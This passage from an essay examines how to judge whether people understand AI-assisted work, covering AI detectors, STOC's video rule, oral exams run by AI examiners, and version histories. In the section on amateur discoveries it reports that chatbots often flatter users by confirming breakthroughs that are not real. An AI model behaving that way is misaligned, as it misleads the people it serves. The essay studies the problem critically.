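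### How many honest authors a detector would flag

Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false flags, because honest authors usually far outnumber the others. Suppose 10,000 students each hand in one essay, and a detector catches 85% of the essays that AI wrote, about the same as GPTZero above, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. How far the university can trust a flag depends on how many students had AI write their essays. One reasonable figure is 9%, the share who said they had used AI to cheat in a survey of more than 95,000 American students that Greenwood mentions. In a course where students have little reason to cheat, it might be 1%.

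| | AI wrote 9% of essays | AI wrote 1% of essays |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 765 of 900 | 85 of 100 |
| Honest essays flagged | 91 of 9,100 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of flagged essays that are honest | 11% | 54% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second, most of the students it flags are innocent. The risk also accumulates. If each essay carries a separate 1% risk of a false flag, a student who honestly writes 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, most of the false flags would probably fall on a few students whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, which would be worse for them because repeated flags look like proof.

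Detectors are much more useful for estimating how many essays AI wrote than for accusing individual students. In the first column, the detector flags 856 essays. If the university knows the detector's error rates, it can work out that AI wrote 900 essays, but not which ones.

Editors can also ask authors whether they used AI. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed answers. The essay opens with its own disclosure, which lists what GPT-5.6 Sol did, such as checking facts and helping with the bibliography. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) is puzzled about what anyone should do with this information. His example is the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. As he understands its rules,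 admitting to AI use won't count against a paper, so authors have no reason to lie, but it isn't clear why reviewers need to know.

Fortnow (2026) says in *How Will We Judge?* that if committees started to judge people by their disclosures, authors would word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Disclosure therefore seems to work best when little depends on it.

### Papers that look better than they are

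In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured AI use in 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers that researchers post online, often before peer review. To train a detector, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They treated a researcher as an AI adopter from the first paper whose abstract the detector flagged.

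After adopting AI, researchers posted 36% more papers than similar non-adopters on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The difference was 53% on bioRxiv, for biology, and 60% on SSRN, for social science and law. AI may not have caused all of this. Researchers in a productive spell write more papers that the detector could flag, so they are more likely to be counted as adopters even if AI didn't make them productive.

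The rise was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the site, compared with 24% to 46% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that part of the extra output is research that the effort of writing in English used to hold back, much as bad grammar hid understanding in the grammar tool example.

Kusumegi and colleagues then looked at whether complex writing still accompanied good research. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal, so it doesn't depend only on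 which papers had been published by the time the data ended.

The researchers conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak work. But their detector almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit what the AI wrote. Among the papers it flags, the most complex may be those whose authors left the AI's wording alone, and people who don't revise their prose may also be careless with their research. Complexity would then be a sign of neglect rather than a disguise. Either way, an editor who still takes difficult prose as a sign of quality will now often be wrong. Editors would need to know whether AI had helped before drawing any conclusion from the style, which is one possible answer to Gasarch's question about disclosure.

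Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on the author's reputation and university instead. As on Freelancer.com, that would hurt able newcomers.

### Correct proofs that nobody can explain

Judging research by its style was always a shortcut, and in mathematics readers can now do without it. An author can write a proof in the formal language of a program such as Lean, which checks that every step follows from earlier ones. If the program accepts the proof, readers can be confident that the theorem is true without following the argument or trusting the author.

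On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. One was a correct proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet (Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*). Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

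Suppose Tom asks an AI system to prove an open conjecture, checks the proof in Lean and submits it under his own name. Readers should accept the theorem, but they have learned very little about what Tom understands. If anyone with the same tools could have submitted the same proof, its likelihood ratio as evidence of understanding is close to 1.

Even after Lean certifies a proof, someone has to understand the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The theorem in the code may differ from the one the author had in mind, as Gasarch (2026) explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. Someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might type "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean would accept a proof, because every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, but the theorem would be trivial. Asking an author to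 explain exactly what the formal statement means would also be a quick first check on the author's understanding.

A clear written explanation is not good evidence of understanding either. Lance Fortnow, who shares a blog with Gasarch, asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one. STOC's *Call for Papers* says the committee will give "substantial weight" to clear exposition and may reject opaque papers without a full review. This should spare reviewers a lot of work, but an author who doesn't understand a proof can have AI write the exposition too.

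### A video with every paper

STOC's organisers are worried about exactly that kind of author. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. People who do this probably couldn't explain their result or say what to study next, and the committee doesn't want speakers who can't answer basic questions. For the 2027 conference it therefore adopted several rules, which it calls experiments:

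- no author may appear on more than five submissions;
- submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and all authors must be human;
- authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose it beyond minor polishing;
- every paper needs a video in which an author explains it.

The cap limits prolific authors but not the number of new ones. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but its list of submissions has 1,665. Some of the growth may come from people who understand their work well and finish it faster, but the total cannot show how much.

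The video is the only direct evidence of understanding that the rules require. It should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author presenting the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. AI may help with the slides and the structure, but a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, though they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

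It is hard to talk sensibly about an unfamiliar proof for 25 minutes, even without taking questions. But an author recording a talk can prepare for as long as they like, have a chatbot write a script and re-record until it goes well. Suppose 90% of authors who understand their paper give a good talk, and 60% of those who don't understand it also do so using a script. A good talk would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and would raise a reviewer's confidence that the author understands the paper from 50% to only 60%. A bad talk would be four times as common among authors who don't understand their paper, and would lower the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 20%.

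If these invented figures are roughly right, the video is better for showing that someone doesn't understand their work than for confirming that they do. But a bad talk is good evidence only if people who understand their work rarely give one. If 30% of them did, because they were nervous or speaking a second language, a bad talk would lower the reviewer's confidence only to 43%, and rejecting papers for poor talks would be unfair to many good researchers.

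The video also tests only part of what understanding involves. It can show someone explaining a proof, perhaps in their own words, but not adapting it when an assumption changes, because the author chooses what to talk about. Feynman's engineering candidate would have done very well in a video about refraction. Only one author has to appear, so the video gives no evidence of what the others understand, though they get the same credit. Questioning every author live would address both weaknesses, but it would take much longer than watching every video once, which would take about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

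The rule may do some good even if it catches no one, because an author who has to explain a proof on camera has a reason to study it first. Someone who spends a week going through the argument with a chatbot may well understand it by the time they record the video.

### Three papers and a chalk talk

Universities that hire researchers can look more closely, because they usually interview only a handful of candidates. Fortnow passes on advice from a group of theory faculty, who suggest that hiring committees consider at most three works produced since July 2026, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. The group also recommends checking more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, through longer mathematical interviews or a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard and the audience can interrupt.

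Limiting a candidate to three papers removes the reward for producing papers in bulk. It also makes questioning practical, since a committee can discuss three papers with a candidate in an afternoon, but not thirty. The limit doesn't test understanding by itself, because the candidate could choose three excellent papers that AI wrote.

Judging people on a few papers also made sense before AI. Huiberts says in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that this is common in Europe, where many job applicants attach three papers and the German and Dutch research funders look at only a few publications. Fortnow asks why it took AI for his field to put quality ahead of quantity.

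Treating papers from before July 2026 as safer evidence seems reasonable, given how quickly AI's mathematical ability has grown. In August, Feige (2026) wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at the major conferences, was becoming more frequent. But the cutoff favours people with long careers. A professor can submit 20 papers from before July 2026 and three from afterwards, while someone who started a doctorate that summer can submit only three. A good chalk talk therefore matters most for the youngest candidates.

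Committees can't easily make up for this with other documents. Theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so a paper doesn't show who did what. Recommendation letters used to help with that, but Fortnow notes that many now seem to be AI-generated. One commenter on the post would ignore such a letter, taking it as a sign that the recommender didn't think much of the candidate. That could hurt a good student whose busy professor used AI only to save time.

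### Amateur discoveries

A researcher has colleagues and reviewers who may notice a gap in their understanding. Someone working alone with a chatbot often has nobody, and the chatbot may praise whatever they produce. eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, warned users of the discussion forum LessWrong that more and more people believed they had made an important discovery with AI when they had not. The typical case involves somebody who has never published in the field, a long conversation in which the chatbot confirms the breakthrough, and new terminology that combines several subjects, often with words such as "quantum" or "recursive". The post proposes three checks:

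1. Give a summary to a different AI system from a fresh account, without saying that the idea is yours, and ask for a critical assessment. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
2. State a specific prediction that could turn out false, publish it in advance and run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, and ask other people for feedback.

The first check takes minutes and removes the main cause of the chatbot's flattery. It is also sensible to decide in advance how much the answer will count, because people who get a critical answer are tempted to take it back to the original chatbot, which may persuade them to dismiss it. But a second AI system can also be wrong, and the post gives no data on how often this check is right.

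Readers objected most to the second check. One pointed out that scientists also do valuable work without a hypothesis or an experiment, for example by explaining results that others have already found. eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that mentioning exceptions would make it easy for people who had fooled themselves to claim one.

The warning can hurt people who may be right. Another reader, commenting on eggsyntax's post, had recognised their own project in the list of signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". They wrote to experts, who never replied, and could not tell whether the experts had dismissed the idea or had just received too many like it. They eventually decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to honestly try to judge it.

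An outsider's AI-assisted result can also be correct, and this has become more likely since the post appeared in September 2025. The STOC committee is concerned that people can now solve important problems in areas they don't know. eggsyntax also says that AI involvement is no reason in itself to dismiss an idea. The post acknowledges that the experimental check doesn't apply to pure mathematics, but there an amateur can now offer a better one, a proof checked in Lean. If Lean accepts the proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim, the result is right, regardless of the author's degree or reputation.

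That still leaves open whether the amateur understands it. One reader suggested that people who claim to have advanced a field should know the state of the art in it, or at least be able to find and follow whatever they are missing. This comes closer to testing understanding than any of the three checks. For example, a physicist could ask someone with a new theory of particles what the existing theory predicts and where the new one differs.

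## How well does questioning people about their work reveal understanding?

A physicist who asks an amateur what the existing theory predicts can follow up on the answer. An oral examination, or viva, also allows live follow-up questions, which an essay or a recorded talk does not. Many universities have turned to vivas. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) found that 21 of 55 institutional policies mention either oral checks or checks on how students made their work.

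### Asking past the summary

Most people can summarise work they have handed in, even if they borrowed it, because a summary only requires having read it. Follow-up questions need to ask for things the finished work leaves out. A good examiner asks for:

1. the reason behind a decision;
2. an alternative the person rejected, and what was wrong with it;
3. what would change under a different assumption;
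4. a response to an objection.

Tom's teacher could have used these questions on his parking report. In this invented dialogue, she starts by asking him to sum it up.

"Raising the price from €2 to €3 would increase the town's income by 27.5%," says Tom, "because drivers aren't very sensitive to the price of parking."

She asks why that means the town earns more. "Because they cut back by less than the price goes up," he says. "The town sells 15% fewer hours but gets 50% more for each one."

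"Then why stop at €3?" she asks. "Did you consider €4?" Tom says €4 would be far too much. "So many people would stay away that the town would lose money."

Tom's summary and first answer are correct, but his second answer gives a reason that sounds sensible and contradicts his own report. If parking falls by 3% for every 10% rise in price, doubling the price cuts parking by 30%. The town would sell 70% as many hours at twice the price and earn 40% more. Someone who understood the report might still reject €4, but for a different reason, perhaps that a figure based on small price rises may not hold when the price doubles.

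One wrong answer could be a slip, so the teacher should ask him to check it against his figures. If he does the sum and corrects himself, he probably understands the model. She could then change an assumption, as she did with the free car park, and finish with an objection, such as the shopkeepers' fear of losing customers. A good reply would point out that parking income can rise even if the shops lose trade. The objection doesn't change the 27.5%, but it may still be a reason not to raise the price.

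The same questions work in other subjects. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests asking students what breaks if a condition is removed from a definition, having them repair a failed argument, or showing them a plausible but false proof. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of about 70 computing teachers, recommends asking students to change their code during the exam, because students can rehearse an explanation of code they have already handed in.

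One teacher at the workshop said that students who had done their own work answered within 30 seconds and knew where to look in their code. The others spent the full ten minutes on the first question, searching through their submissions. However, the teacher may have decided who had done the work partly from these conversations.

Examiners can also give the answer away. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a typed exam, run by AI, whose grading accounts for this. One question is about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Students get full credit if they describe this set-up after only a general prompt, partial credit if the examiner has to ask who takes part, and no credit if they only repeat what the examiner has said. After reviewing transcripts from a course with 11 students,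 Challen and Zilles still found they needed to do more to ensure that grades credited only the students' own ideas.

Follow-up questions also take time. *Oral exams in introductory statistics class with non-native English speakers* (2024) describes a ten-minute exam with four questions, in which the lecturer had to rush from one to the next without probing the answers. Two questions with follow-ups would probably have revealed more.

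### Programs their authors could not explain

Students commonly failed to answer questions about their own programs before chatbots could write them, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a student cheated. In autumn 2020, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen questioned students on a Finnish beginners' course about short programs they had just submitted (*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, 2021). After the first exercise, about a third got at least one of three questions wrong. Nearly all could name the inputs to their function, but 28% could not explain the difference between returning a value, which lets the rest of the program use it, and printing it on the screen.

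*Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen, 2023) reports a spring 2021 study of 291 engineering students in a course that had a programming prerequisite. The students wrote a program to calculate average rainfall, and all but 13 of the programs passed the automatic tests. Just after the students submitted their programs, they answered two or three simple multiple-choice questions that software had generated from their own code. 27% of the students got at least one wrong.

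Some of these students may have copied from a friend, or adjusted their code until it passed, which was possible because they could submit it up to ten times. Others may have understood the program but not the question. Many students on the 2020 course were writing in a second language, and some confused technical terms. In the 2021 study, students who failed to pick out the variable names in their program did no worse in the rest of the course than those who succeeded, but students who wrongly answered a question about how the program worked earned significantly fewer points. So the question about names may have tested vocabulary more than understanding.

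A student who can't explain a program may still have written it. Suppose 30% of students who wrote their own program fail a short set of questions about it, as do 60% of those who had AI write it. A teacher who thought there was a 20% chance that a student had used AI should raise that to 33% if the student fails, which means the student still probably wrote the program.

A good explanation doesn't prove the student wrote the work, either. Another teacher at the workshop recalled a student whose code obviously came from AI, but who had a good answer to every question. The teacher wanted to give a lower mark but couldn't explain why. As with Ines's secret chatbot, a penalty would be fair if the rules banned AI, but it wouldn't mean the student failed to understand the code.

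### An AI examiner at New York University

Many students on a New York University course about managing AI products handed in thoughtful analyses of their projects but could not explain a single decision in them when asked in class. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the AI examiner its authors built in response, which talks to each student aloud. The examiner checks the student's identity, asks about the goals, data and design of their project, and then discusses a case from the course. The final exam took 22 minutes on average for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 30 minutes for 37 students in spring 2026.

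Grading cost about $0.29 per exam in autumn and $0.96 in spring. A $99 monthly subscription covered all the spoken conversation, but a larger course would exceed its limit, and each half-hour exam would then cost about $3.40. Two human graders would have cost about $750 for a class of 36, or roughly $21 a student.

Three AI models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, graded each transcript on five criteria, such as how well the student had framed the problem. They then read one another's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos measured the models' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually consider 0.80 or higher good.

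| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha before reading the other scores | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Alpha afterwards | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| All three gave the same score, before | 29% | 49% |
| All three gave the same score, afterwards | 74% | 86% |

The later figures show strong agreement, but the graders were no longer independent by then. Three teachers who compare marks and then revise them will also agree more, whether or not their marks become more accurate. In the autumn, Gemini first gave an average of 16.3 points out of 20 and Claude 13.0. After revision, Gemini's average fell by 1.3 points and Claude's rose by 0.9, but the data don't show which model had been more accurate at first. Ipeirotis and Rizakos point out that the models cited passages from the transcripts when they changed their scores, though the researchers can't rule out that the models simply moved towards each other's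 scores.

Agreement, even among independent graders, doesn't show that an exam is valid. If all three graders gave high marks for confident talk, alpha could be 1 even though the exam measured confidence rather than understanding. AI-run job interviews have the same problem.

The study has no independent measure of understanding, such as a supervised written test of the same material. The closest it has is an informal check, in which the instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 autumn exams themselves. The instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model, but after reading the evidence that the stricter models had cited, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. Accepting them may have been right, but it is weak validation because the arguments came from the models being evaluated. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say that they have shown reliability but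 not validity.

Graders can also agree with each other when an exam was badly conducted. The AI examiner was supposed to choose one of eight cases at random, but in the first week it chose the same case in six of seven exams, so early students could have told later ones what to prepare. It also asked several questions at once in 31% of its turns. For the spring exam, Ipeirotis and Rizakos chose the cases with a random number generator and added a check that reduced the share of turns with several questions to 11%. The students sat the exam at home on camera, and the camera might not show a hidden earpiece.

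### Comparing oral scores with other grades

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026), a study at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, compared oral scores with something outside the exam. The 247 students, who were taking an operating systems course, could use AI to write their programs. An AI system then gave each student 16 minutes to answer three questions about particular lines of their code, with answers typed at a locked-down computer. One AI model graded the conversation and was given only the code that the examiner had quoted, while another graded the code without access to the conversation.

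If the oral exam measures understanding, students who do well in it should also tend to do well in other courses, and they did. On the exercise for which the whole class was due to sit the exam, oral scores had a correlation of 0.42 with average grades in the rest of the degree, compared with only 0.05 for code quality. Automatic tests of whether the programs worked were hardly more useful, because at least half of the students got full marks on each of the two exercises that used them.

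This is better evidence than agreement among graders, but other abilities could also produce the correlation. Students with good grades may be better at writing answers, for example. Students who typed more got higher oral scores, and controlling for answer length reduced the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35. No human examiner questioned the same students, so nobody knows whether an experienced teacher would have given similar marks.

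Two cases show what the oral score can add. One student's code looked strongly machine-generated, but the student could explain step by step how it worked and scored 92. Another, who scored 69, could not explain a command that ends a loop in their own program, insisted that the loop kept running, and then said they had not written that line. Sarne and colleagues did not factor suspicions about who had written the code into the grade, but passed them to staff.

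A single exam was still a rough measure. Students' scores on two exams correlated at only 0.31. When the model graded the same transcript five times, the scores typically stayed within a point of each other, so marking wasn't the main problem. The two exams covered different programs, and a student may have understood one better than the other. Three questions also test only a small sample of what a student knows. If chance caused all the inconsistency, a course would have to average about nine exams per student for two such averages to correlate at 0.8. The true number is probably lower, but a single exam still shouldn't decide much on its own.

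Human examiners seem to do no better. Sarne and colleagues cite an introductory computing course in which staff gave each student two five-minute oral exams, and the two scores correlated at 0.34.

### Examining a whole class

Oral exams can take little staff time in small classes because there are no scripts to mark. *Experiences with Remote Examination Formats in Light of GPT-4* (2023) estimates from its authors' own courses that oral exams take less staff time than open-book home exams when there are fewer than 30 students, and more when there are about 40 or more. For larger classes, one option is to question students in groups.

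In *The Conversational Exam*, Barba and Stegner (2026) describe examining 58 engineering students at George Washington University in ten half-hour sessions over two days. Five or six students sat around a table with their laptops. Each drew a question from a bag, then wrote code while explaining it aloud, with the screen visible to everyone. Once everyone had taken a turn, they drew harder questions from a second bag. Students could ask AI to explain an error message but not to write code.

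One instructor asked the questions, another marked the answers, and a teaching assistant kept time. For every question they had prepared a marking sheet with the expected solution, a hint, an easier version and a harder follow-up, such as what would change if a matrix were not symmetric. A student who answered quickly got the follow-up, and one who struggled got the hint. This let the instructors probe without thinking up questions on the spot, and students in different sessions got similar help.

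The exam took 15 hours of staff time, while half an hour with one examiner for each student would have taken 29. But each student had only about five minutes to answer. The questions were about the course rather than work the students had handed in, so the exam can show that a student lacks the skills their homework required, but not whether they understand a particular assignment. With 58 students and 30 questions at each level, some questions must have come up more than once, which gave later groups a chance to hear about them.

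The class average was about 80%, and Barba and Stegner write that it was "quite clear" who had engaged with the course. They may be right, but they report no other measure to check the marks against. Their claim that nobody can fake live coding by memorizing is too strong, because Feynman's engineering candidate did well on a problem he had learned and failed only when the wording changed.

Another way to save time is to question only some students. One teacher at the computing workshop calls on a few each week without announcing in advance whose turn it is. Suppose a teacher with 200 students questions a random 10% of them after each assignment. At 15 minutes each, the conversations take 5 hours instead of 50. A student has a 90% chance of escaping each time, so the chance of being questioned at least once in ten assignments is

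1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

About 35% of students would never have to explain their work, and 26% would have to at least twice. Random checks are therefore a poor basis for grades but a reasonable deterrent. If 80% of students who don't understand their work fail a check, a student who never understands it has a 57% chance of failing at least once over the ten assignments. If 10% of students who do understand their work also fail, a student who always understands it has a 10% chance of failing at least once. A first failure should therefore lead to a second conversation rather than a penalty.

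A teacher could instead arrange the draw so that every student gets exactly one conversation, but students who had already had theirs would know they wouldn't be questioned again. Random selection avoids this and also lets the teacher estimate the share of all submitted work that students can explain. Ten assignments would produce 200 conversations, enough to estimate that share to within about 7 percentage points.

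Expecting questions may also lead students to study their work. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor et al., 2026) describes a beginners' programming course at Utah State University that let 96 students use AI freely. Each week, the students explained their program in a 15-minute interview, usually with a teaching assistant. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment's mark. The students pasted in more of their code than the previous year's class, which suggests that they used AI more. Their exam scores were about 2% higher than those of earlier classes, but the difference could be due to chance.

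That is reassuring, given how much other students have lost by letting AI do their practice. But the course also moved its lectures to video and used class time for exercises, which may have helped. The exams were the same as in earlier years, so some students may have known what to expect. Fowles and colleagues can't separate these effects from the effect of the interviews.

The costs vary widely, and the figures below mostly leave out the work of writing questions.

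| Oral exam | Students | Time in the exam | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course cited by Sarne and colleagues | 628 | Two 5-minute conversations each | About 180 staff hours |
| Barba and Stegner's group exam | 58 | One half-hour group session | 15 staff hours |
| Utah State interviews | 96 | 15 minutes a week each | 24 staff hours a week |
| NYU's AI examiner | 73 | 22 to 30 minutes each | $0.29 to $0.96 per exam for grading, plus a subscription |
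| Bar-Ilan's AI examiner | 247 | 16 minutes per exam | At most $1.37 per exam for the AI models, plus about 40 staff hours for the term |

The AI examiners are cheap enough to question every student several times, which would help make up for the unreliability of a single exam. Repeating the exam would not correct an error that the AI makes every time, such as giving too much credit for long answers.

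### Strict examiners and shared rubrics

Human examiners differ in how strict they are. Challen and Zilles cite a study of a British clinical exam for doctors in which these differences changed about 1 in 25 pass or fail results. Examiners may also be kinder to students they know. Ipeirotis and Rizakos note how easily teachers give their own students credit for things they believe the students understand but have not said.

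The usual remedy is a shared rubric, a set of written criteria for each mark. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite earlier research that found oral exams more reliable when examiners used one and settled the criteria in advance. But a rubric doesn't guarantee agreement. In another study that Challen and Zilles cite, 28 people graded students' work on an introductory programming course with the same rubric and hardly agreed at all. Their task should have been easier than grading an oral exam, since they could reread the work.

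Examiners probably need practice in applying the rubric together. A workshop participant described a course of 200 students where 10 to 15 teaching assistants sat in on the first round of interviews as a group and reviewed projects from earlier years before they worked alone. Akbar and colleagues give no figures on whether this made the marks more consistent.

A stricter option is to script the whole exam, which treats students more equally but prevents the examiner from pursuing a suspicious answer. Barba and Stegner's prepared hints and follow-ups are a reasonable compromise. Students may still dislike exams that adapt to them. Some students at New York University thought it unfair that the questions weren't equally difficult for everyone, and some of Barba and Stegner's students made the same complaint about drawing questions at random.

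### Anxiety, stammering and second languages

Many students find oral exams stressful. At New York University, 83% of those who answered a survey in autumn said the AI oral exam was more stressful than a written one. In spring the share was 63%, after Ipeirotis and Rizakos made several changes, including replacing a copy of a professor's voice that students had found aggressive. But in *Oral Exams in Shift to Remote Learning* (2021), students in three courses with oral exams reported stronger positive emotions, such as hope and pride, than negative ones, such as anxiety.

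These findings are compatible, because a student can find an exam more stressful than a written one and still feel proud of it. Stress makes the exam less valid only if it lowers the marks of people who understand the material, and surveys of students' feelings can't measure how often that happens.

Speaking quickly is a separate skill from understanding, and it is much harder for some people, including those who stammer, process speech slowly or work in a second language. The New York examiner at first treated five seconds of silence as a dropped call and asked, "Are you there?" Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't stop the interruptions, so Ipeirotis and Rizakos plan to allow 30. One international student knew the material but had trouble "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English".

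A failed oral exam, like a bad talk in a STOC video, is weaker evidence that someone doesn't understand their work if people who do understand often perform badly too. Suppose that 80% of students who don't understand their work fail, along with 10% of those who do. An examiner who gave a student a 50% chance of understanding before the exam should lower it to 11% if the student fails. If 30% of students who understand but are speaking a second language fail, and the other figures stay the same, a student in that group who fails has a 27% chance of understanding. Assuming that everyone who fails doesn't understand would therefore misjudge more than twice as large a share of the second-language speakers who fail.

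Ipeirotis and Rizakos think wider use of their exam would require adjustable time limits, a practice run and a typed alternative. They have already added a live transcript so students can see whether the system has misheard them. But they have not systematically studied students with disabilities or checked whether the scores are fair to different groups. Some students with anxiety said they found the AI less stressful than a typical exam.

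The Bar-Ilan exam already includes several of these accommodations. Students type their answers, which removes the disadvantage of a stammer and lets them revise their answers before sending them. They can choose between Hebrew and English, and those entitled to extra time get 19 minutes instead of 16. The clock stops while the AI prepares a question. In 88% to 98% of exams, depending on the exercise, at least three minutes were left when the last question appeared. On two of the three exercises, students who ran out of time scored about as well as those who finished, so slowness doesn't seem to have lowered their scores much there.

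Typing favours people who write easily. It can also cause technical problems. In one case, switching between Hebrew and English garbled a student's answer, and staff corrected the mark after an appeal. Sarne and colleagues tried to limit the reward for fluency through the grading rules. A short, correct answer gets at least 3 points out of 5, and forgetting a variable's name doesn't bring a score below 4. Longer answers still tended to score higher, perhaps because students who understood more also had more to say.

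Examiners can rely less on fluency by giving people a task that takes little talking. Tom's teacher could let him work out on paper what a €4 price would do, and a programmer can point to the line that would have to change. A student who struggles to explain but gets such tasks right probably understands more than the conversation suggested.

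## What can drafts, edit histories and work logs prove?

An oral exam tests what people can say about their finished work. Teachers can also ask for process evidence, which is any record of how someone made the work, such as drafts, edit histories, logs and time spent. This evidence can bear on whether the person did the work (authorship), how hard they worked (effort) and whether they grasp the result (understanding).

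| Record | What it contains | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | The whole text at a few moments | Authorship, if the ideas develop between drafts |
| Version history | What appeared in a document or disappeared from it, and when | Authorship and effort |
| Keystroke record | Every key press and the pauses between them | Authorship, if it shows that someone composed the text rather than copied it |
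| Code commits | Saved stages of a program, usually with a note on each change | Authorship and effort, and some understanding if the notes give reasons |
| Notebook | Plans, calculations and failed attempts | Understanding, if it explains why the person changed course |
| AI chat transcript | What the person asked for and what the AI supplied | Authorship of particular ideas, and understanding if the person corrects the AI |
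| Time on task | How long the person worked, or had the file open | Effort |

The time someone spends on a task can be informative when it is extreme, as with the Chinese pupils who finished their homework quickly and scored highly, or when it reflects care, as with the freelancers who spent longer on their applications. But a student may take four hours over an essay because they are stuck or left the document open during dinner.

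Version histories and commits are good at showing when a lot of text arrives at once. Some teachers at the workshop that Akbar and colleagues describe split programming projects into very small steps and look for the large, sudden changes typical of pasted AI code. But an honest student who writes in one program and pastes the result into another would produce the same kind of change.

A chat transcript can show where pasted text came from. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, lets researchers replay each session. In one, the student copied most of the assignment into ChatGPT and eventually pasted a complete essay into the editor without changing it. Another student developed the initial ideas and structure but took new content directly from ChatGPT. The replay shows that this content came from ChatGPT, but not whether the student understood it.

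### Same hours, different evidence

Records of typing and revision show that someone typed and changed the text, but a revision reveals a choice only if the reason for it is visible. In this invented example, Ines and Tom each spent three hours on their parking reports.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 50 minutes | Plans the report and writes that income would rise by 50% | Types the introduction from the first sentence to the last |
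| Monday, 40 minutes | Changes 50% to 27.5% and comments, "Forgot some drivers will stop coming" | Types the calculation, with 27.5% correct at the first attempt |
| Tuesday, 60 minutes | Works out the income at €4, then deletes it because the 3% figure may not hold for such a big rise | Types the discussion and fixes spelling mistakes |
| Tuesday, 30 minutes | Writes the summary | Writes the summary and swaps two paragraphs |

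Ines's history contains a mistake, her reason for correcting it and an alternative she rejected, all of which a good examiner would ask about. We would expect a history like Tom's whether he had typed out a chatbot's report or worked everything out on paper first.

Suppose 40% of students who understand their work leave visible reasons like these, and so do 10% of those who don't, perhaps because a friend explained the corrections. A teacher who began 50% confident in each student should become 80% confident that Ines understands her report, but should lower her confidence in Tom only to 40%, because many people who understand their work leave no such reasons.

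Giving marks for such comments would make them less informative. If 80% of students who understand and 60% of those who don't started writing them, a comment would raise the teacher's confidence from 50% to only 57%.

### A course that required version histories

In *Reviewing students’ version histories for AI*, Joseph Reagle describes a semester at Northeastern University in which students had to share the history of every written assignment. Many wrote their longer pieces, of about 1,500 words, in an hour or two the night before the deadline, often going from the first sentence to the last with few edits. The students who excelled spent around four hours over several days, and began with an outline and notes on their sources.

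Reagle suspected that a few of the drafts written straight through were AI text. But if many students write that way, such a draft is weak evidence of copying. The edit histories were more useful for explaining low marks, because they showed that some students never revised their work or used earlier feedback.

Only one student shared a chatbot session. The student had given the chatbot brief prompts to create a thesis, find and summarise sources and write an outline. The rules allowed this, but Reagle told the student that it wasted opportunities to learn. An edit history alone could not have shown where the thesis came from.

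Reagle believes the policy reduced misuse of AI. That is one teacher's impression, without a comparison class.

### Telling composing from copying

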